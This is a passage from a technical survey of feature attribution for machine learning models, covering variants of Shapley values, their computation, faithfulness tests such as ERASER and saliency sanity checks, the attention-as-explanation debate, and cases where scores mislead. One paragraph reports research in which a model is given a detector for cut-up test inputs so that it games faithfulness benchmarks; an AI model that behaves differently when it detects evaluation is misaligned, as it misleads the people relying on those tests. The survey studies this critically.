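Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct because an explanation of a model is about what causes the program's output. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Entering a different income doesn't change the number entered for age, even if income and age are closely related in the population. They say that if the question is what the program does with its inputs, the calculation should break the relation between those inputs.

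Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with conditional expectations, but these were hard to calculate, so they assumed that features were independent and used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think that the approximation is the right definition and that other researchers were mistaken in trying to improve it.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the conditional version. In an audit of a model that deliberately ignores a sensitive feature, a nonzero score could make the auditor believe the model uses it. They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional method gave nonzero scores to the ignored features. Its scores could also change greatly with small changes in the data. When they added a tiny amount of noise, hardly any two patients had exactly the same value for any feature,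 so knowing one feature was enough to identify the patient and therefore the model's output. Every feature then got the same score.

The noise comes from looking for exact matches in the training data. Averaging over similar patients reduces it, though Sundararajan and Najmi point out that there is no clear rule for how similar the patients should be. The problem of ignored features remains even if the conditional distribution is known perfectly, as in Janzing and colleagues' example.

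They themselves prefer a single baseline, and they prove that Shapley values with a baseline are the only scores that satisfy a longer list of axioms. Under one of these axioms, changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the scores. But the proof assumes a given baseline, which the user still has to choose.

The two critiques disagree about what counts as a fault. One example is the model *x*₁ + *x*₂, where each feature is 1 or 2 but *x*₁ is usually 2 and *x*₂ is usually 1. At (2, 2), *x*₂ gets the higher score under both ways of averaging. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the two features play the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because *x*₂ is further from its average and so does more to explain why the output is unusual. Their view seems right if the question is why this output differs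 from the average.

Supporters of the conditional version worry mainly about impossible inputs. *shapr* warns that interventional scores can be misleading when features are highly dependent, partly because the model's outputs for implausible combinations of feature values mean little in practice. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that the alternatives emphasize the model's algebra too much and the statistics of the data too little.

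Specifying the question resolves much of this dispute. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the interventional version for explaining the model itself and the conditional version for explaining the wider system that includes the data. For example, finding out whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex requires an interventional Shapley value, because a conditional one can be nonzero even if the model ignores sex. The conditional version is needed to measure how much an applicant's sex reveals about the score the model is likely to give them. The interventional version still has the problem of unrealistic inputs, which gets worse as the features become more closely related.

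Neither version is the settled default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but Sarpong and Commey report that KernelSHAP, one of the best-known estimators, uses the interventional version by default.

### Causal Shapley values

A third option is to use what people know about causes in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature but not the season. Interventional scores are the same for a 13°C day in autumn and a 13°C day in winter, even though 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues think a good explanation should reflect this difference, since the season affects rentals through the temperature.

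Their value function is the average output if someone set the known features to their values and the other features responded. Setting the season changes the expected temperature, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Suppose a model outputs 10 times the temperature, both features average zero, and the expected temperature is half the season's value. On a day when the season is 2 and the temperature is 3, the output is 30. Setting the season first raises the expected output from 0 to 10, and then setting the temperature raises it to 30. Setting the temperature first raises it from 0 to 30, and the season then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the season gets (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and the temperature gets (20 + 30)/2 = 25. The interventional scores would be 0 for the season and 30 for the temperature.

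Conditional scores are also 5 and 25 here, but they would stay the same if cause and effect were swapped. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature. With the same numbers, the conditional method would give the temperature a score of 5, because the temperature is a clue to the season. The causal method would give it 0, because changing the temperature would not change the season.

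A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. In the bicycle example, it gives the season 10 and the temperature 20. Heskes and colleagues think either answer may be preferable, depending on the context, but they show that adding a causal link with no strength can change the asymmetric scores. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If someone declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, even though neither the data nor the model has changed.

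Calculating causal scores requires causal knowledge that a data set alone often can't supply. Heskes and colleagues' method can work with a partial ordering of the features, but two analysts who disagree about the ordering will get different scores for the same prediction.

The term "interventional" is used for two different methods. *Rational Shapley Values* uses it for the method that Heskes and colleagues call causal, while Janzing and colleagues and the SHAP software use it for the method that ignores relations between features.

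### Calculating the scores

A set of *n* features has 2ⁿ coalitions, and an exact calculation needs the value of each one. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and twenty have about a million. If the value function averages over 100 rows of data, twenty features would require about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty features.

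The simplest approximation draws random orders of the features. For each order, it starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, and records how much the value changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all the orders drawn. In the 10-20-30 example with the zero baseline, a single order gives *x*₁ either 10 or 40. The typical error is 15 after one order, 1.5 after 100 and 0.75 after 400, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The scores add up to 60 however few orders it draws, because each order accounts for the whole difference, so an exact total doesn't mean that the individual scores are accurate.

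KernelSHAP gets the same values by regression. Like LIME, it runs the model with different features missing and fits a linear stand-in, but Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A coalition of *s* features has the weight

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the stand-in has to match the model exactly on both. In the 10-20-30 example, this means that the scores must add up to 60. The other two coalitions have equal weight and would prefer *x*₁ to have a score of 10 and *x*₂ to have a score of 20. Since a score of 20 for *x*₂ would mean 40 for *x*₁, the best compromise for *x*₁ is halfway between 10 and 40, which is 25.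 KernelSHAP gives exact values if it uses every coalition, but in practice it samples them.

Methods for particular kinds of models can be much faster. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. TreeSHAP handles models made of many decision trees by following all the coalitions down each tree at once. Its running time is proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves and *D* the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 230,000 steps, compared with more than a billion coalitions for thirty features.

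TreeSHAP can calculate either interventional scores or scores based on conditional averages, which it estimates from the training examples that reached each branch. The two kinds of score differ when features are correlated, so even an exact algorithm can produce two sets of scores for the same model.

DeepSHAP calculates Shapley values for small parts of a neural network and combines them. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function *x*₁·*x*₂·*x*₃ to show that this can break the axioms. If the network first multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂, the features' scores at (1, 1, 1) are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it first multiplies *x*₂ by *x*₃, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, and the Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each.

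The conditional version also requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which is usually unknown. Analysts have to estimate it for a great many coalitions, typically by fitting more models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large models pretrained on tables of data for this. The resulting scores depend on the quality of those models as well as on the model being explained.

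### Tokens in a language model

For a language model, the players can be the tokens of a prompt, and the value can be the probability of a particular answer. For the album claim, the players could instead be the two sentences of the text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of "supported" is 0.30 with neither sentence, 0.35 with only the sentence that names the album, 0.40 with only the sentence that gives the date, and 0.92 with both. The naming sentence adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.52 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.285. The dated sentence adds 0.10 or 0.57, so its score is 0.335. Each sentence gets substantial credit even though neither does much alone, which suits a case where one sentence contains "it" and the other is needed to know what "it" refers to.

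A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions, a number with 302 digits. Even sampling 100 orders takes about 100,000 runs of the model. Using whole sentences as the players requires fewer runs.

Grouping tokens also changes the scores. If an answer requires two input sentences, each gets half the credit. Splitting one sentence into two players, both required for the answer, divides the credit equally among three players, so the other sentence's share falls to a third.

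Choosing a value function is as awkward for text as for tables. Deleting "released" leaves "It was on July 1, 1997", which is unlike most of what the model saw in training. A conditional value function would fill the gap with words that fit the context, but text is often very predictable. In a passage about a rapper, the word after "Puff" is almost certainly "Daddy". Whichever of the two tokens was added first would then get nearly all of their joint credit, regardless of how the model used each one.

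### Other ways to divide the output

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only one of Shapley's axioms that model explanation needs. Many other rules also divide the whole output. One family changes the probabilities of the different orders. For instance, if *x*₁ always comes first in the 10-20-30 example, the scores with the zero baseline are 10 and 50. Another family leaves the 10 with *x*₁ and the 20 with *x*₂ but changes how they share the 30. Splitting it in proportion to what each feature contributes alone gives *x*₁ another 10 and *x*₂ another 20, for scores of 20 and 40.

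A rule based on proportional sharing can give ignored features no credit even when the value function is conditional. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe one such rule, "proportional marginal effects". It is a global method, because it divides up the variance of a model's outputs across all its inputs. In their example, the model is *X*₁ + *X*₂, and a third feature, which the model ignores, is correlated with *X*₁. At a correlation of 0.8, Shapley values assign 34% of the variance to *X*₁, 50% to *X*₂ and 16% to the ignored feature. Proportional marginal effects assign 50% each to *X*₁ and *X*₂ and none to the ignored feature.

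They also describe recent work that changes the value function instead. For the model *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, whose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.5, the conditional Shapley values at (2, 1) are 3.75 and 0.75. The newer value function gives 3 and 2, which are each feature's own value plus half of the product. These values don't depend on the correlation, and they add up to the full output of 5 instead of its difference from the average. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider them more faithful to the model's formula but acknowledge that no ground truth exists to test this.

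Some alternatives give up efficiency as well. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions, weighting every coalition equally. For *x*₁·*x*₂·*x*₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature changes the output in only one of the four coalitions it could join, the one that contains both other features. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

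The Shapley-Taylor index reports interactions separately instead of dividing them among individual features. For the 10-20-30 example with the zero baseline, it gives 10 to *x*₁, 20 to *x*₂ and 30 to the pair, which matches the model's formula. This makes the explanation longer, since a model with twenty features has 190 pairs.

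## Faithfulness to the model

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same prediction even when every calculation is right. To find out whether the scores describe what the model did, researchers have to compare them with the model itself. Comparing them with what people expect is easier, but it doesn't show whether the scores describe what the model did.

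### Agreement with human highlights

*ERASER* (2019) is a collection of language datasets in which annotators marked the snippets that support each label. A new highlighting method can be tested by counting how many of the words it marks match the annotators' words. For the album claim, suppose annotators mark the title and the date, but the model answered "supported" because the text contains the word "debut", which happened to go with that label in its training data. A highlight of the title and the date would match the annotators' words perfectly and a highlight of only "debut" would match none of them, even though only the second is faithful to the model.

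Matching an explanation against human highlights measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because someone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. Human highlights are even less useful when the model's answer is wrong, since they mark the reasons for the right answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so anyone who looks for an input where the two differ will eventually find one. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it.

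### Deleting or keeping the marked features

The most common checks delete words and rerun the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes the two measures that *ERASER* introduced for this:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the highlight)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the highlight alone)

A faithful highlight contains what the model relied on, so removing it should lower the predicted probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only the highlight should lower it little (low sufficiency). With the invented probabilities for the album claim, highlighting the dated sentence gives a comprehensiveness of 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, which looks good, but a sufficiency of 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, which looks too high. Highlighting both sentences gives a comprehensiveness of 0.62 and a sufficiency of 0.

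Deleting one feature at a time can miss a feature that the model uses if another feature can replace it. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple rule-based model that scores the taste of a beer from a review. For "Tastes good, refreshing", it returns 0.6. Deleting either "good" or "refreshing" leaves the score at 0.6 because the other word is worth the same.

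A more serious objection is that the shortened inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models shows how this can mislead even when every rule is known. The model assigns each opinion word to the nearest mention of taste, smell or appearance, and returns the score for smell. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the output is −0.3, from "peculiar". Blanking out "peculiar" moves the output to 0. Blanking out "Tastes" moves it to −1, because "horrible" now attaches to "smell". By the size of these changes, "Tastes" matters more than twice as much as "peculiar". That accurately describes how the model responds to a text with a missing word, but it poorly explains how the model scored the original review.

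A model can also exploit how unusual these inputs are. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that distinguishes whole texts from ones the test has cut up, so that the model can respond to the fragments in whatever way scores well. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while task performance stayed the same. Without the detector, LIME's highlights scored only 0.16. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if the developer could have trained the model with the test in mind.

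### Retraining after removal

Researchers can make the shortened inputs less unfamiliar to a model by training it on them. In remove and retrain, they delete the top-ranked features from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. If it falls further than after random deletions, the top-ranked features carry information about the label.

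However, the scores were for the original model, not the new one trained for the test. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only *x*₁, although *x*₂ is always equal to it. A new model trained without *x*₁ would do just as well with *x*₂, so *x*₁ would seem unimportant in the test. The test measures how much information about the label remains without certain features, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them.

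The blanked-out areas can also reveal the label. If a method always blanks out a beak-shaped area in pictures of birds, the new model can learn to identify birds by the shape of the hole.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried a cruder test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. At each stage they drew new maps and compared them with the originals. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

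Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative slopes at each step back through the network, gave almost the same picture however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM and which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes. The fine detail that makes such pictures convincing is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about cats.

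The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the scores' signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, every background pixel scores zero whatever the slopes are, so the map always shows the digit.

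In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients map from such a network for a legitimate one. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

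Later summaries differ slightly on how many methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two as fully passing both tests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also counts SmoothGrad as passing the randomised-weights test, but notes that its map came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector.

The textbook calls the test a bare minimum, which seems right. A method that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass. Researchers sometimes infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of image model and takes the large changes in the maps as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees, but the changes show only that the maps depend on the weights.

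### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read text word by word and were common before transformers. They reasoned that if the weights do explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace used a correlation that compares how two rankings order each pair of words. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, so they agreed on about 68% of pairs. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was only about 0.1. Simpler networks that didn't mix information between words before the attention step had much higher correlations, from 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification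 tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the mixing caused the low correlations. In a recurrent network, the numbers stored at the position of "waste" also contain information about the surrounding words, so a high weight at that position isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste", but moving that attention to "was" barely changed the prediction. They often found such alternatives, and concluded that a heat map of attention could mislead people about why the model made its prediction. One exception was a model that looked for diabetes in hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction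 a lot, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. A network calculates its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights directly, separately for each text. Their success isn't surprising, since the average film review had 179 words and they could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number. But they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

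Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to copy the original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. They found such models, but the weights differed less than in earlier work. They then tested whether the weights helped a simpler model that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original model's weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 when all words counted equally. With the weights from one of the copies, it scored only 0.700. The original weights evidently contained information about which words were useful, and the alternatives had lost much of it.

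They also found that learned attention barely helped on some of Jain and Wallace's tasks. For the baseball and hockey posts, the original network scored 0.942 with learned weights and 0.934 with equal ones. If attention hardly improves a network's performance, we can't learn much about attention in general by changing it without affecting the output.

These results are compatible, because attention can indicate which words tend to be useful without showing that they caused a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one, and they concede that the copycat models should worry anyone looking for the one true account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that people who want to know the importance of each input word use methods designed to measure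 it, such as gradients. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate would continue.

### Planted causes and direct interventions

Researchers can also test an explanation method by constructing data in which a known feature determines the label, training a model on that data and checking whether the explanation identifies the feature. The model may not have learned the intended rule, though, and a method that finds a simple planted feature may still miss a more complicated natural one. Another option is to change a feature directly and compare the effect on the model's prediction with the score the explanation gave that feature.

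In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed applied both approaches to features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had broken down the activity at one layer into 32,768 patterns, which were the players in the Shapley calculation. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using these patterns. SHAP then scored each pattern's contribution to the probe's answer.

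To create a known cause, they made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the only opinion word in a sentence, and another 100 by adding an opinionated clause to a neutral one. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the patterns whose activity had changed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that SHAP ranks a randomly chosen pattern that changed above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, which is hardly better than chance.

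GPT-2 did react to the deletions. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of them, compared with 70% of the insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many patterns. A simpler explanation may be that SHAP barely distinguishes a pattern that has just gone silent from one that was never active in that sentence. For their linear probe, a pattern's SHAP score is proportional to how far its activity is from its average. Most patterns are silent most of the time, so a silent one scores close to zero.

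Researchers increased the activity of 116 patterns in GPT-2 one at a time and measured how much the model's preference between two words changed. On a nonlinear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. However, the sizes of their scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects, and the signs of the scores did not reliably indicate the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about causes.

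The mismatch may come from the probe rather than from SHAP, because the scores explained the probe while the interventions tested GPT-2's own output. SHAP could have described the probe perfectly even if the probe relied on patterns that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose its next word. Interventions also have a problem similar to the deletion test's, since they can put a network into internal states that no real text would produce. The experiment covered one layer of a small, old model on one task, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

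### When faithful methods disagree

Even complete knowledge of a model doesn't always settle which explanation is right. Camburu and colleagues show this with a model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

A model gives a score of 0.7 to a review that calls a film "good" and then "nice". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have raised the score to 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. A minimal sufficient subset is a smallest set of features that gives the same output on its own, and here it contains only "nice". The Shapley values don't show that "good" was redundant in this review, while the subset leaves out the model's use of "good" when "nice" is missing.

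The gap is wider for a review that contains "nice" and "very good", which the model scores at 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so they rank "nice" as about three times as important as "very", even though the rule that produced the output does not use "nice".

The deletion tests don't resolve this either, because each one favours a different explanation. Deleting "good" and "nice", the top two words by Shapley value, lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. Deleting "very" and "good", the minimal subset, lowers it only to 0.7, so the Shapley ranking scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "very" and "good" preserves the output of 0.9, while keeping only "good" and "nice" gives 0.7, so the minimal subset scores better on sufficiency. Both explanations describe the model accurately. Shapley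 values average over what would happen with various words missing, while minimal subsets identify which words are enough to produce this output.

Sometimes neither the minimal subset nor the Shapley values are very informative. Another model from Camburu and colleagues adds up a beer's scores for appearance, smell and taste. In a review with an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), smell and taste cancel out and the total is 1. The minimal subset includes only the appearance. The Shapley values cover all three aspects, but they are 0.15 for the word "smell" and 0.03 for "taste", although the model treats the aspects alike. Camburu and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of explanation and warn against judging one by the other's standard.

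### Correlated features and retrained models

Retraining the model can also produce disagreement, even when the method stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of global importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

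To prove this, suppose two features are so closely related that one trained model relies more on the first and an equally good model relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say the first above the second. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the second feature.

If the features *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, the models *f* = *x*₁ and *f* = *x*₂ make identical predictions on all real data, but interventional Shapley values rank *x*₁ first for one and *x*₂ first for the other. Conditional Shapley values score the features equally in both models, so the explanations don't conflict. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many faithfulness tests rest on the assumption that models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. This example casts doubt on that assumption,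 because it would make the interventional scores unfaithful even though they describe both models correctly.

If a training procedure treats two features exactly alike, each is equally likely to rank as more important, so two independently trained models will rank them in opposite orders half the time. Caraker and colleagues apply this to a lender whose data include income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining with a different random seed could change which one the lender reports as the main reason for refusing a loan. Real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, so their order will often change less than half the time.

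The three authors are independent researchers. Their theorem needs little outside endorsement because the proof is short enough for readers to check, and the authors have verified it with proof-checking software. Their empirical claims need more caution until other groups repeat the work. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also derive a formula for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, so the first feature chosen takes most of the signal it shares with other features. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that a model will use the first one chosen about 5.3 times as much as the second, but in their experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5.

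The theorem doesn't rule out faithfully ranking a single model's features. It also takes the attribution scores as given, so a ranking can be "faithful" in this sense even if the scores would fail a deletion or intervention test. The paper proposes retraining the model at least 25 times and averaging the sizes of the SHAP scores, which reportedly reduces reversals to under 1% and produces ties between interchangeable features. This average describes what training on the data tends to produce, so a person refused a loan by one of those models would still need the scores for that model.

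## What a score implies about the model's behaviour

Even when Shapley scores are exact, raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the model's output, and a feature with a score of zero may still matter. A loan applicant who is refused and then given the scores for the lender's model will probably assume otherwise.

### A positive score where the output is falling

A feature can have the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways when it increases. For example, the models *f* = *x* and *g* = 3*x* − 2*x*² each have one feature, and both outputs go from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 1. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the feature a score of 1 in each model, because a single feature has to receive the whole difference. But raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 raises *f* to 1.1 and lowers *g* to 0.88, because *g* peaks at *x* = 0.75 and is already falling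 at the input. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the output peaks in between.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an input has a positive score but raising it would lower the output. The model is 2 − (*x* − 1)², and *x* follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the average output 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so *x* gets a score of +2. Since the score is positive and their *x* is above average, this person might try to raise *x* further. But 2 is the highest output the model can give, and raising *x* to 1.5 would reduce the output to 1.75.

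The sign of a score can mislead even in a linear model. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 2 points for every $1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes $3,000 less than average. If debt is independent of the other features, its score is −2 × −3 = +6, even though borrowing more would lower the output. Someone who knows the model is linear can recover the slope by dividing the score by the difference in debt, since 6 / −3 = −2. For *g*, the same division gives 1, but the true slope at the input is −1.

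The size of a feature's score is also a poor guide to how much a small change in that feature would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two features are 0.1 and 100, the output is 10 and each gets 5. Raising the smaller one by 0.1 doubles the output to 20, while raising the larger one by 0.1 increases it only to 10.01.

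Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a duplicate feature changes the scores, much as splitting a sentence into two players does. Suppose knowing *A* or *B* alone leaves the expected output unchanged, but knowing both raises it by 1. Each feature then gets 1/2. If the analyst adds a feature *C* that always equals *B*, the conditional value function gives *A* 2/3, and *B* and *C* 1/6 each. If *B* is a sensitive feature such as sex, its score has dropped by two thirds, even though the model behaves the same on all real data.

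### A zero score for the feature that fixes the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small model in which the only feature that matters to a prediction gets a score of zero. It has two features, each either 0 or 1:

- *f*(1, 0) = *f*(1, 1) = 1
- *f*(0, 0) = −1/2
- *f*(0, 1) = 3/2

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. As long as *x*₁ is 1, the output stays at 1 whatever *x*₂ is. Changing *x*₁ to 0 would raise it to 3/2. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, *x*₁ gets a score of 0 and *x*₂ gets 0.25. The scores come from these expected outputs:

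| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

*x*₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 when it comes first and lowers the output by 1/4 when it comes second, so its average contribution is zero. *x*₂ adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 1/4.

The scores for *x*₁ against individual baselines cancel when averaged. Against the baseline (0, 0), *x*₁ scores +1/2 and *x*₂ scores 1. Against (0, 1), *x*₁ scores −1/2 and *x*₂ scores 0. Both features score 0 against the other two baselines. Only the comparison with (0, 1) identifies *x*₁ as the one feature that made a difference, and averaging hides this.

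The misleading score can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the model more generally, with outputs of 1 − 6α at (0, 0) and 1 + 2α at (0, 1). At (1, 1), *x*₁ then gets a score of 0 and *x*₂ a score of α. With α = 100, the model outputs −599 at (0, 0) and 201 at (0, 1), and *x*₂ gets a score of 100, although the model's behaviour when *x*₁ = 1 has not changed.

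The problem also arises in models with continuous features. Létoffé and colleagues describe another model whose features can take any value between −1/2 and 3/2, and whose output equals *x*₁ whenever *x*₁ is at least 1/2. At (1, 1), the slopes are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, correctly showing that only *x*₁ affects the output near that point. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for *x*₁ and 1/2 for *x*₂. This model's output jumps at *x*₁ = 1/2, but Létoffé and colleagues also give a model without jumps that has the same scores.

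Kumar and colleagues suggest reading SHAP scores as explaining why the output differs from the average. A defender of SHAP can reply, on this reading, that the scores were not meant to show which feature fixes the output. In the four-input example, the output is 1 and the average is 3/4, so the scores divide a difference of only 1/4. Learning that *x*₂ = 1 raises the expected output unless *x*₁ is already known, while learning that *x*₁ = 1 can raise or lower it. Scores of 0 for *x*₁ and 1/4 for *x*₂ are therefore a reasonable way to explain the difference.

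This is a good defence of the calculation, but anyone who uses it can't also treat a zero score as a sign that a feature doesn't matter. Under the null player axiom, a feature that never changes the model's output gets zero, but a feature can also get zero because its contributions cancel out.

Researchers do infer from a Shapley value near zero that a feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the rules that decide who can join a clinical trial. The researchers in that study concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

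### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the misleading zero to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. They replace the expected output with a value of 1 if fixing a set of features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take, and 0 otherwise. In the four-input example, *x*₁ alone is worth 1, *x*₂ alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 1, so the new scores are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

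Marques-Silva and colleagues took the idea from the study of voting power, which Shapley worked on in the 1950s. A voter has power if joining a losing coalition can turn it into a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit here if fixing its value can turn a set of features that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction. Irrelevant features always score zero and all others score above zero, though an estimate from a limited number of random orders can give a relevant feature zero.

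A corrected score of zero still applies to only one prediction. At (0, 1), for example, neither feature alone guarantees the output of 3/2, so both are needed and each gets a score of 1/2. An auditor who found a corrected score of zero for one applicant's sex therefore couldn't conclude that the model ignores sex for every applicant.

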